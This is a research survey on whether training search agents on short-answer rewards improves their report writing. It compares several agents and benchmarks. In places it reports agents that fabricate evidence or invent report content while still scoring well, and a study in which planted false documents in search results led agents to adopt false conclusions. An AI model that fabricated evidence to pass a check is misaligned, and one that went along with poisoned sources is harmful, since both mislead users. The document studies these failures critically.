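DR Tulu did far worse on Mind2Web 2. It scored 1.6%, or about two of the 120 tasks, when Xie and colleagues tested it, although its 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench matches QUEST-30B's score. They concluded that it was good at writing reports but not at tasks with objective conditions, and did not test it further. Its short searches may be part of the reason, since Shao and colleagues limited it to ten tool calls in training. It is also a smaller model than Tongyi or QUEST-30B. Still, a good score for reports doesn't guarantee that an agent can satisfy a long list of exact requirements.

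### How Tongyi was trained

Both comparisons treat Tongyi as an example of short-answer training, but the training its developers describe in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) only partly fits that category.

The questions for its final stages also have short, checkable answers. The developers built them by combining methods from WebSailor, WebShaper and WebDancer. One question describes a mounted infantry unit using clues about a gold discovery, a commemorative coin and a war with a neighboring country, then asks which regiment it was later exchanged for (the 12th Cavalry Regiment). During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for format, style or citations.

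Earlier training stages covered more than short-answer questions. Before fine-tuning, the developers continued the base model's training on synthetic examples of planning, choosing between possible actions, and drawing conclusions from long, messy tool results. They also added examples of calling software functions in simulated environments, and some general text to preserve the model's other abilities. Some fine-tuning examples required the agent to update a written summary of its findings at every step, which is closer to report writing than a one-line answer is.

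At the end, the developers averaged the weights of several versions of the model that had "different capability preferences". They don't identify those preferences, so one version may have been better at reports.

Tongyi may have written reports during its short-answer training. Its developers define the agent's last action as producing an in-depth report, and they graded its answers to mathematics problems by hand partly because it wrote detailed reports for those too. If it also wrote reports during reinforcement learning, its reward depended only on the answer inside them, so a well-argued report would have received the same reward as a poor one with the same answer.

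Tongyi's developers tested it only on questions with definite answers and list the faithfulness of its reports among the things they still want to improve. Tongyi is therefore a good example of an agent trained with a short-answer reward, but its report scores reflect much broader training.

### MiroThinker's reports

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) contains the best report scores for agents trained on short answers. The team automatically generated 50 research requests and graded the agents' reports for quality and factual accuracy. MiroThinker-1.7-mini has 30 billion parameters, and MiroThinker-1.7 is stronger. MiroThinker-H1 adds checks on individual steps and on the final evidence while the agent works.

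| Agent | BrowseComp | Report quality | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 67.9 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 | 76.8 | 79.1 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research | not reported | 76.4 | 85.5 |

H1 scored highest for quality among the 13 systems tested. Averaged over both measures, it came second to ChatGPT (78.0 against 81.0) and ahead of research agents from Google and Anthropic. MiroThinker did not train only on short answers, so these scores are weaker evidence that such training transfers to writing reports.

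Much of the model's training used questions with short, checkable answers. The MiroMind Team generated multi-hop questions from linked documents and web pages. In a stage that taught the model to prefer some rollouts over others, the team ranked rollouts only by whether the final answer was correct, though it also filtered out malformed or incomplete ones. The reinforcement learning reward combined correctness with a penalty for bad formatting. The team mentions no rubric for reports at any stage.

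As with Tongyi, however, an earlier stage taught the agent to plan, reason and summarize partial findings. That stage also included general instruction-following data, which may well have contained long answers. The team describes the fine-tuning examples only as expert rollouts with several steps of reasoning and tool use, which could include reports. The results show that an agent can write good reports without being rewarded for them, but not that the short-answer questions taught it to.

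MiroThinker-H1 scores 20.3 points higher than the mini version on BrowseComp, but only 1.4 points higher on report quality and 0.7 higher on factual accuracy. Most of the BrowseComp gain comes from H1's extra checking, which is better suited to choosing among candidate answers than to improving an essay. The grader may also have trouble distinguishing good reports, since the top five systems are within 1.4 points of each other on quality. But if finding single answers were the main obstacle to writing good reports, such a large BrowseComp gain would probably have improved the reports more.

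The evaluation is small, and the MiroMind Team ran it on its own agents. At least one contributor to the project also contributed to the framework that supplied the requests and grading method.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the change in report scores that short-answer training causes. For a base model b, tested with the same tools, prompts and graders e throughout, it is

transfer = S(b after short-answer training, e) − S(b, e)

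where S is the report score. The comparisons above mostly subtract the score of one finished agent from that of another, so the base model, the training and often the tools all change at once. Neither Tongyi's nor MiroThinker's developers give a report score for the model they started from. That score could be high. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the base model for QUEST-35B, did better on reports before fine-tuning than after it.

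WebExplorer-8B offers the closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it was trained from Qwen3-8B and Shao and colleagues tested both. It beats the one-search version of Qwen3-8B on all four benchmarks, by 17.2 points on HealthBench, 8.7 on ResearchQA, 3.4 on DeepResearch Bench and 2.1 on ScholarQA-CS2. Its average lead on the first three is 9.8 points. On DeepResearch Bench, it scores 5.5 points higher for following instructions and 4.3 higher for comprehensiveness, but only 1.5 higher for insight. These differences are roughly consistent with practice at searching helping an agent gather material but doing little for its analysis.

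WebExplorer and the baseline differed in more than training. WebExplorer could search repeatedly, while the baseline got one set of results and a generic instruction to end with a "final answer", which does little to encourage a long report. WebExplorer had also imitated a stronger model and may have picked up some of that model's general writing ability.

The version of Qwen3-8B that, like WebExplorer, ran its own searches is a fairer comparison in one respect. WebExplorer beats it by 21.6 points, excluding ScholarQA-CS2. But that version did worse than the one-search version on the same three benchmarks, so it seems to have used the tools badly. Part of WebExplorer's advantage probably comes from having learned to use its tools, which other kinds of training could also teach.

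Tongyi and MiroThinker show that an agent trained with a right-or-wrong reward can write a good report, but not how much the short-answer questions contributed. Measuring that requires training the same model on different data and testing each version in the same way, as Shao and colleagues did on a smaller scale with DR Tulu's fine-tuning examples.

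## Controlled tests of transfer in both directions

The fine-tuning examples for DR Tulu included both reports and short answers, so Shao and colleagues could train the same model with and without each kind.

### Removing one kind of example

The full set contained about 16,000 rollouts, nearly all by GPT-5. Shao and colleagues kept a short-answer rollout only if its final answer was correct. The averages in the table combine their figures for the separate question sources.

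| Type of request | Examples | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,251 | 3.5 |
| Short answers, in the style of BrowseComp | 916 | 8.6 |
| Other short answers | 4,885 | 2.7 |

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on the full training set, on the report examples alone, and on the short-answer examples alone. Without the report examples, scores fell substantially on every report benchmark. Without the short-answer examples, report scores hardly changed, but accuracy dropped noticeably on short-answer tests, including 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. They concluded that short-answer examples alone do not reliably prepare a model for open-ended research, but that some are worth including to preserve other abilities.

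The short-answer version trained on fewer examples, but that probably isn't why it wrote poor reports. In a related experiment, training on about 800 mixed examples, or 5% of the full set, raised report scores considerably. The short-answer version trained on seven times as many.

The evidence that short-answer examples don't improve report scores is weaker. Those scores largely stopped improving once the model was trained on half of the full set, and the report examples alone make up 64% of it, so removing the same number of examples at random would probably have made little difference too. The experiment shows that 10,000 report examples are enough without short answers, but short-answer practice might still help a developer who has far fewer reports.

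Most of the short-answer questions were also much easier than the obfuscated ones that developers now generate. Apart from the 916 in BrowseComp's style, GPT-5 needed fewer tool calls to answer them than to write the reports, so they offered little practice in persistence. A model that imitates short answers also learns to write briefly, so its low report scores don't necessarily mean it found too little information.

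### Short answers with long explanations

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*. They trained Tongyi DeepResearch further, only on short-answer questions, and its average on the four report benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 64.2.

The aim was to teach the agent to delegate. A main agent splits a question into parts and hands them to subagents, copies of the same model that start with an empty context. For each part, the main agent writes a brief that explains what to find out, why it matters and what it has already established or ruled out. The subagent searches and returns a report with citations. The main agent sees this report but not the searches behind it, which leaves more room in its context for the rest of the investigation.

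In one published example, the task is to identify an Australian motorway. The clues include a northern section that had opened by late 2025, an earlier name for the route, and a lead builder that had completed the first segment of a national rail upgrade. The main agent gave three subagents different groups of clues, and all three identified the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The main agent then found that the clue about the builder didn't quite fit, and sent two more subagents to check the contractor and the funding. After those checks, it wrote an explanation with citations and gave the answer.

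Lan and colleagues took questions from the REDSearcher and OpenSeeker datasets and collected rollouts from existing models working in this way. They discarded rollouts that had a wrong final answer, repeated identical tool calls, or cited nonexistent sources. They then fine-tuned Tongyi on the rest, including the subagents' work, and used no reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | SearchSwarm |
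|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 46.5 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Average | 50.0 | 64.2 |
| Average without ScholarQA-CS2 | 51.2 | 59.1 |

At least half of the 14-point gain in the four-benchmark average comes from citations. Without citations, Tongyi could not score above 50 on ScholarQA-CS2, so better content could have added at most 3.5 points there. The other 29 points of the increase on that benchmark must come from citations, and they add about 7 points to the average.

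Without ScholarQA-CS2, the gain is still large, at about 8 points, and puts SearchSwarm slightly ahead of DR Tulu, which averages 58.0 on the same three benchmarks after reinforcement learning on reports. This shows that an agent can reach this level without any open-ended requests in its latest round of training. SearchSwarm is a bigger model than DR Tulu, however, so the comparison doesn't show that its training was better.

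The comparison with Tongyi has some weaknesses. Tongyi's scores match those published by Shao and colleagues, who had replaced the model that summarizes web pages for it. Lan and colleagues also tested SearchSwarm on only 200 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA. With samples of that size, chance can move a score by a few points, which matters more for the 6.6-point gain on HealthBench than for the 13.5-point gain on ResearchQA.

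Delegation also lets SearchSwarm do more work on each request. Lan and colleagues measured how much this matters on short-answer questions by switching delegation off. SearchSwarm then scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for Tongyi under the same conditions. With delegation, it scored 68.1% on the full benchmark, so roughly a third of its improvement on BrowseComp remained without delegation. Lan and colleagues describe no such test for reports, so part of the 8 points could come from the extra work.

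Lan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the transfer. The first is that delegation teaches the agent to divide a complicated question into parts and pursue several possibilities at once, which also makes a report more thorough. The second is that the agent had to write a full explanation with citations even when the answer was only a name.

The instructions for these explanations told the agent to write for a reader who knew nothing about the topic, identify everything the question described, and cite evidence that each condition was met. If several candidates remained, it had to give the evidence for and against each one and explain why it rejected the others. It also had to state what it could not confirm and list its references at the end. The subagents had similar instructions, plus one to combine their findings into a coherent account instead of listing them. Much of the training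 text was therefore a kind of short report, even though every question had a short answer.

This makes the second reason very plausible, especially for the citation scores. A simple test would be to delete the explanations and subagent reports from the same rollouts, train a second model on the rest, and compare its reports with SearchSwarm's.

SearchSwarm therefore tests short-answer questions, but not a short-answer reward. Such a reward doesn't depend on explanations, so an agent has no particular reason to keep writing them. SearchSwarm was trained to imitate explanations directly, and some of its examples came from a stronger model whose general writing ability it may have picked up. The developers still used the stored answers to discard failed research automatically. This may be a good way to use short-answer questions in training report writers, since the answers help select which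 rollouts to imitate and the explanations provide writing practice.

It is also unclear how much of the result depends on Tongyi's earlier training, which covered much more than short answers. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on exactly the same examples. This model had no special search training beforehand, but it still scored 66.5% on the 200 BrowseComp questions. They don't give its scores for reports, so we can't tell whether the examples alone were enough for that task.

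### Changes at each stage of QUEST's training

Xie and colleagues followed one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, through the stages of QUEST's training. They compared four versions:

- the original model
- the model after fine-tuning on example rollouts
- a version that first practiced summarizing its research notes and extracting relevant facts from web pages, and then had the same fine-tuning
- the final agent, which added reinforcement learning with rubrics and a check on citations

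Fine-tuning raised scores on most of the tests with objective answers but lowered report scores to below the original model's. Practice in summarizing and extracting improved results overall. Reinforcement learning then raised report scores substantially but slightly lowered scores on HLE and GAIA, and the final agent did best overall.

The drop shows that fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks can make reports worse even when the mixture contains thousands of reports. The data included 4,485 rollouts for open-ended tasks, which call for reports, and 19,435 for objective ones. Many of the objective tasks set a long list of conditions instead of asking for one name. The drop therefore doesn't establish that learning to find facts damages report writing.

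The quality of the example reports may be part of the reason. Xie and colleagues kept a report if it scored at least 0.475 in a comparison with a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The formula is

score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

where J is the judge's overall grade. A score of 0.475 means that the candidate earned about 90% of the reference's grade. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a newer model than Tongyi, which did the research for these reports, and may already have written better ones than some of those it had to imitate. The large share of objective tasks is another possible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

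Reinforcement learning also used both types of task, with 864 objective tasks and 269 open-ended ones. Its effect on reports could come from the open-ended tasks, from the reward for citations, or partly from the objective tasks. A run without the open-ended tasks would have measured transfer directly.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the small losses on HLE and GAIA came from specializing in research and readable reports at the expense of general reasoning. The losses could also be due to chance, because the tests used only 130 questions from HLE and 103 from GAIA. At those sizes, a change in four or five answers moves either score by three to five points.

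They also compared model sizes by fine-tuning versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on the same examples. Even the smallest did well at finding facts, and it matched or beat some much larger systems on HLE and GAIA. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 24.9% on HLE and 70.5% on GAIA. On the two report benchmarks, however, the 2-billion-parameter model was far behind the larger ones.

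All the sizes had the same training data, so the small model's weakness in reports can't come from a lack of examples. Writing a good report apparently depends more on model capacity than finding a fact does. If so, a small agent could gain a lot on short-answer questions and very little on reports, and transfer results from an 8-billion-parameter model might not hold for a much larger one.

Some of the small model's success at finding facts is due to GPT-5-mini, which summarizes web pages and notes for it. The small model still has to choose searches and recognize an answer in a summary, but it must organize and write the final report without such help.

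### From reports to short answers

Transfer can also run from reports to short answers. Shao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on reports changed DR Tulu's accuracy on short-answer questions. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *RubricEM* on another 8-billion-parameter agent. Its reinforcement learning also used only open-ended requests, with separate grades for planning, research, review and the final answer.

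| Test | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after | RubricEM, before | RubricEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, single facts | 75.5 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | not tested | not tested | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

Both agents improved on every test, although neither had practiced short answers during this stage. DR Tulu gained 3.3 points on average and RubricEM gained 5.7. RubricEM's higher absolute scores are weak evidence of better training, because the two teams used different search tools. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% on SimpleQA with RubricEM's tools and 70.5% with DR Tulu's.

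Most of the improvement in DR Tulu's average score comes from WebWalkerQA. The gains on SimpleQA are negligible, and those on 2Wiki are small enough to be partly chance. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same 300 answers to 2Wiki questions twice, the scores differed by 1.3 points.

DeepSearchQA accounts for 70% of RubricEM's total gain. Without it, the average rises by only 2.3 points. DeepSearchQA rewards exhaustive searches, so it is more like writing a report than the other three tests are. The gain may be so large because an agent that has learned to cover a subject thoroughly should be better at completing a list. SimpleQA also left RubricEM little room to improve.

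Part of the benefit may come from rewards for the searching itself. Shao and colleagues gave DR Tulu a small bonus for running up to three searches, and RubricEM's grades covered the research stage directly. Both agents had also learned to answer short questions during fine-tuning, so their results show that training on reports can improve this skill, but not that it can create it.

These tests are much easier than BrowseComp. An untrained Qwen3-8B answered 52.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly after a single search using the question's original wording. BrowseComp's writers rejected questions that easy. Strong agents have used dozens of tool calls on each BrowseComp question, while DR Tulu typically made three or four per question during training.

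Neither team included BrowseComp in its short-answer tests, so there is no direct evidence that training on reports teaches an agent to pursue an obscure fact. The nearest evidence comes from DeepSearchQA, where Li and colleagues found that DR Tulu's score rose only from 5.3% to 8.3% after 1,900 steps of reinforcement learning. RubricEM's much larger gain on the same test suggests that the result depends heavily on the agent's tools, its starting skills and how its developers reward research.

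### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains copies of the same model separately with short-answer and rubric rewards, then compares their reports. A controlled test would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and train copies of it with reinforcement learning in three ways: with right-or-wrong rewards on short-answer questions, with rubric rewards on reports, and with a mixture of the two. All three versions would have the same tools and the same limits on searches and total computation, and would then take the same short-answer and report tests.

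If S₀ is the report score of the starting checkpoint, and S_short and S_rubric are the scores after training with each reward, then the share of the possible improvement that short answers provide is

share = (S_short − S₀) / (S_rubric − S₀)

provided that rubric training improves the reports at all. A share near 1 would mean that the proxy task works about as well as training on reports. A share near 0 would mean that the agent learns almost nothing useful for reports from short answers, and a negative share would mean that its reports get worse. The mixture answers a separate question. If it beats rubric training alone with the same total computation, short-answer questions teach something that is worth the time taken away from reports.

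The starting checkpoint can affect results even after reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues found that a model without any fine-tuning earned the highest reward during training on reports, but did worse on the benchmarks than one first fine-tuned on just 5% of their examples. The checkpoint should also be able to write a cited report before the experiment begins. Otherwise, the model trained on short-answer questions might fail only because it never learned the report format.

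Running the short-answer training in two forms would show whether writing explanations improves later reports even when nobody grades the explanations. In one form, the agent would give only the answer. In the other, it would first write an explanation with citations, as SearchSwarm does, but its reward would still depend only on the answer. Scoring citations separately from content would keep a change in format from being mistaken for better research.

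Computation is harder to equalize than the number of questions. Searches for obscure facts can take 100 tool calls, while DR Tulu's reports took only a few. But grading short answers is almost instant, because a program can compare them, whereas QUEST's evaluations took about four minutes per response on average and up to thirty. A fair budget would have to count the computation used by both the agent and the grader.

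Li and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding reports, starting each run from the same checkpoint and using the same search tools, judge and number of steps. Adding a run with a short-answer reward would turn this comparison into a test of transfer. Each of their runs lasted 600 steps and took about eight days on 16 H100 processors, or roughly 3,100 processor-hours. At that rate, three runs for each of the three kinds of training would take about 27,600 processor-hours, close to the 27,000 that Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu's final run. Harder questions with longer searches would take more processor time, and 600 steps might be too few, since some of DR Tulu's report scores looked flat early in training and improved only later.

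## What a short-answer reward does not teach

A short-answer reward, R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y\*), compares the final answer ŷ(τ) with the stored one and ignores the rest of the rollout τ. For any two rollouts of the same question,

if ŷ(τ₁) = ŷ(τ₂), then R(q, τ₁) = R(q, τ₂)

Suppose one attempt at the question about Bobby Stokes's goal traces the referee, the club and the final, cites a source for each step, and answers "83rd minute". Another attempt finds the number in a search snippet, invents the earlier steps, and gives the same answer. Both receive a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

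It doesn't follow that the agent will stop citing sources. Training makes a habit more common if attempts that include it succeed more often than other attempts at the same question. For a habit h, the difference is

Δ(h) = P(correct | h) − P(correct | not h)

Checking a candidate against the remaining clues probably has a positive Δ, so an agent can learn to do it without a separate reward. Adding references after the answer has a Δ close to zero. The agent may still add them because of earlier training, and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve such habits, but the reward does not strengthen them. A long discussion of the evidence could have a negative Δ if it uses up the token limit before the agent answers.

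Even a positive Δ doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the habit. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) says the central assumption of outcome rewards is that optimizing the final answer will also produce a good searcher. It lists bad habits that appear in agents trained this way, such as answering from memory when the question needs current information, repeating queries, and sending malformed or empty ones.

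### An exam question recast as a report request

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turned 50 questions from HLE into requests for reports. For each question, an expert in the field identified the ideas behind the answer and its explanation, then wrote a request for a report on those ideas. The expert removed anything that gave away the answer but kept guidance on what the report should cover.

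One request is about value iteration, an algorithm for finding the best long-run strategy when choices have uncertain results. The algorithm repeatedly improves an estimate V of how much future reward each situation offers. Under standard conditions, each update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ:

‖V_{k+1} − V\*‖ ≤ γ ‖V_k − V\*‖

Here V\* is the true value and γ, a number below 1, is the discount applied to rewards that come one step later. A short-answer question might ask how many updates guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its original size when γ is 0.9. The answer is 44, the smallest k for which 0.9^k ≤ 0.01.

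DEER's request asks for a report on the conditions under which value iteration converges at such a rate. The report has to define the concepts, examine the roles of rewards and discounting, discuss practical factors and cases where convergence fails, and identify open questions. Someone who can work out the number 44 would still have to:

- find a source for the theorem and for each claim about how the algorithm behaves in practice
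- cover the cases outside the formula, such as γ = 1 or rewards without an upper limit
- notice when two textbooks state different conditions, and explain why
- separate what mathematicians have proved from what people merely observe in practice
- decide how much background the reader needs and which practical factors matter, since the request doesn't specify them
- arrange the definitions, argument and exceptions so that each part prepares for the next

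Han and colleagues grade reports on seven dimensions, divided into 25 subdimensions, which they drew from 80 published standards for expert writing. Only one subdimension, the accuracy of factual claims, is close to what a short-answer reward measures, and the reward checks the accuracy of a single claim.

### Citing evidence for each claim

*SOAR* (2026) describes a case in which Search-R1 failed to retrieve a key piece of evidence, fabricated evidence instead, and still gave the correct answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) found shortcuts and hallucinations that pure outcome rewards fail to catch. Both papers warn that training on such rollouts can reinforce these faults. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct final answer is not enough to tell whether the agent relied on the evidence it retrieved.

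Neither *SOAR*'s example nor the general argument establishes how often this happens. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label errors in complete rollouts. On 100 multi-step search questions from the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 41 correctly but produced only 19 rollouts without an error. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from flawed rollouts, and a right-or-wrong reward would have given them full marks. The most common flaw was stopping before collecting enough evidence.

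MiroThinker, an agent trained largely on short-answer questions, had 73 correct answers and 72 error-free rollouts on the same benchmark. It may have rarely made errors on the way to a correct answer, or the judge may have overlooked errors when the answer was correct.

Training prompts can also discourage explanations. One prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tells the agent to answer "without detailed illustrations" and gives "Beijing" as an example. If an agent includes its source in the answer field anyway, a strict grader lowers its score. For example, if the stored answer is "83rd minute", then "83rd minute, according to match reports" scores 0 by exact match and 0.5 by token-level F1.

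A short-answer reward gives an agent no incentive to learn to cite. None of these studies counts an agent's citations before and after training, so it is unclear how much the reward contributes to the missing citations in benchmark reports. The prompt and the example rollouts also affect whether an agent cites, and SearchSwarm learned to cite by imitating explanations of short answers.

### Covering a subject

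Training on single-answer questions doesn't necessarily make an agent give up early, even though such questions let it stop at the first correct answer it finds. Yu and colleagues compared MiroThinker with GPT-5-mini on 403 search questions from four sets. Their judge found that MiroThinker stopped too soon on 18 questions and GPT-5-mini on 174. MiroThinker's more common faults were writing poor queries (79 questions) and ignoring useful evidence it had already retrieved (50). Because the models and their training differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it is consistent with developers' reports that agents search longer after reinforcement learning on hard questions.

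Persistence and coverage are different skills, though. An agent can make a hundred searches for one football match without having to decide which other matches belong in a report. In DEER, the research agents tended to rely on a small number of references, despite being built to search widely. Han and colleagues tested commercial systems and agents with various kinds of training, so this is evidence of a gap in coverage but not of what caused it.

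### Weighing sources that disagree

On the web, many pages may repeat a false claim while only one contains the evidence against it. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) recreated this situation in *EchoSpec* with 1,114 multi-hop questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they had a model write a short passage that stated a plausible wrong answer without support. They then added one, three or eight paraphrases of that passage to the collection and left the passage with the real evidence in place.

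They then counted how often each agent switched to the false answer on questions it had previously answered correctly. With eight copies, Search-R1 switched on 66% of its questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from, switched on 61%. Most of the weakness therefore existed before reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes it worse, but the results of their own training run, which used exact match on the same base model, were more mixed. The last column in the table is derived from the other three.

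| Agent | Copies | Found the real evidence | Switched after finding it | Switched without finding it | Switched overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% | 45% |
| After training | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% | 35% |
| Before training | 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% | 58% |
| After training | 3 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 72.2% | 60% |
| Before training | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 62% |
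| After training | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 67% |

The trained agent found the real evidence more often in every condition, and a single false copy misled it less often. But when it missed the evidence, it was more likely to accept the false claim. An exact-match reward could explain both changes. Finding the right passage helps an agent answer, but doubting a claim that several passages repeat rarely helps if the training collection contains no planted falsehoods.

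The agents also accepted unsupported passages that happened to be true. Eight copies of an unsupported statement of the correct answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. In training, an agent would have received the full reward for these correct answers.

Agents that write reports have similar trouble. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench. They added these documents to the search results of two open research systems, each running on three different models. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without the added documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added.

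In a separate comparison, the agent adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it saw the documents at the start, and in 85.5% when it saw them just before writing. Continuing to research after seeing the documents evidently gives an agent some chance to correct a false belief.

The agents' models could recognize the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, all judged false. But a model that can check a document when asked may not do so during a long task. In one system, adding an instruction to verify evidence lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

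Zhu and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their results can't be attributed to short-answer rewards. *EchoSpec* does compare an agent before and after such training. The reward's effect was small compared with a weakness the base model already had.

### Declining to answer

There is much stronger evidence that the reward does not teach agents to admit ignorance. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) models a search agent as either giving an answer or declining to answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, declining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

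If an agent's best guess has a probability p of being correct, guessing earns p on average, so it beats declining whenever p is above zero. Yang and colleagues give the general rule for a reward that subtracts λ for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only if p > λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With exact match, λ is 0 and so is the threshold.

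Under GRPO, a refusal still never gets a higher advantage than a guess. If some guesses in a group are right, the wrong guesses and the refusals all get the same negative advantage, and if none are right, every advantage is zero.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect by hiding the passage that stated the answer to some questions, along with any other passages they found that revealed it. The agent's prompt allowed it to decline. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward, it declined on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. The model, prompt and test questions stayed the same, and three runs gave similar results, so the training caused the drop.

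However, the base model's refusals were not very selective. All the models Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the base model must have declined around 40% of the questions it could have looked up. Training removed many of these needless refusals along with the justified ones.

Developers filter out training questions without a correct stored answer, so the agent never sees one it should decline. Even a reward for justified refusals would have no effect with these questions.

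A report writer may be sure of one claim, doubtful about another, and unable to find anything on a third, and needs to convey these differences rather than just answer or decline. *EchoSpec* doesn't measure whether short-answer training affects this kind of hedging. It also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, which is whether an agent that claims to be 70% sure is right about 70% of the time.

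Some report-writing systems fill gaps with invented content. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two systems, looking for content with little or no basis in the retrieved sources. A GPT-5 judge found such content in 25 reports by Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, and in 80 by Step-DeepResearch, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. The judge may have favored reports written by its own model.

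Step-DeepResearch's reports still averaged 48.0 for quality on DeepResearch Bench, higher than DR Tulu's 45.4. An agent can evidently get a respectable report score while inventing material, so replacing the short-answer reward with a general report grade would not necessarily prevent this.

### Working out what a request needs

An agent trained on obfuscated questions gets no practice at deciding what a vague request calls for, and current agents are weak at this. When Han and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade reports on a scale of 1 to 10, the five research agents averaged 7.3 for format and style but only 4.5 for fulfilling the request. They scored particularly low on scope because they often failed to explain what their reports covered, left out and assumed.

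Agents can also lose track of a request that they understood at the start. Yu and colleagues found that 51 of the 100 reports by Open Deep Research drifted from the user's goal or instructions, compared with 7 by Step-DeepResearch. They attribute this to the material that builds up during a long search, which can crowd out the original request. The difference between the two systems suggests that design greatly affects how often agents drift. Neither study compares agents trained with different rewards, so the lack of practice is only a plausible cause.

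### Organizing an argument

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) studied whether readers can follow and check the reasoning in a report. They collected requests from report benchmarks and from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu, ran the web searches themselves, and had models write reports from the results. Three trained annotators then compared pairs of reports.

Among the reports that often lost these comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found three recurring faults:

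- Claims that are plausible on their own contradict each other elsewhere in the document.
- Smooth transitions join statements that have no real logical connection.
- Conclusions lack a warrant, which is the step that explains why the evidence supports them.

A report on value iteration would lack a warrant if it claimed that the algorithm runs faster with a lower discount factor γ but never mentioned that γ determines how quickly the error shrinks. Readers who know the subject can supply the missing step, but others have to take the claim on trust.

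Versions of the models that reasoned at length before writing did not consistently beat the ordinary versions, and some did worse.

The study also illustrates why developers find it hard to reward good argument. Without a list of criteria, the annotators' agreement was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With criteria written for each pair of reports, agreement rose to 0.71, but it was still only 0.42 on whether a report was internally consistent. Automatic judges had other weaknesses, and tended to prefer longer reports even when their logic was no better.

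These faults appeared in reports by general-purpose models, so training search agents on short answers did not cause them. Rewarding the final answer cannot directly correct them either.

### Whether search is the harder part

A defender of short-answer training could accept all this but argue that it matters little, because finding information is the harder part of research and base models already write well. On this view, developers should train search and not writing.

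In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answered far more questions correctly when they received all the evidence, which is good support for the first half of the argument. But each of those questions has one answer. Testing the argument for reports would require giving models the documents and evaluating the reports they write.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, did this with 96 published survey papers, mostly in computer science. They turned each survey into a request and supplied the papers in its bibliography, which often ran to more than a million words. They also drew up a checklist of about 200 items from each survey. A report gets 1 for an item it covers correctly, 0 for one it omits and −1 for one it gets wrong. For a group of items k with total S_k, the score is

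Score_k = min(1, S_k / θ_k)

where θ_k is the total that counts as good enough. If a group lists ten methods and θ_k is 8, a report that describes five correctly, gets one wrong and omits four has a total of 4 and scores 0.5.

The models wrote either in one pass from summaries of the papers, or in stages, with a plan and a closer reading of selected papers for each section. Precision in the table is the share of items mentioned in the report that were correct.

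| Model | One pass, score | One pass, precision | In stages, score | In stages, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 69.5 | 17.3 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 79.8 | 30.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 79.9 | 35.5 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 85.5 | 33.3 | 95.3 |

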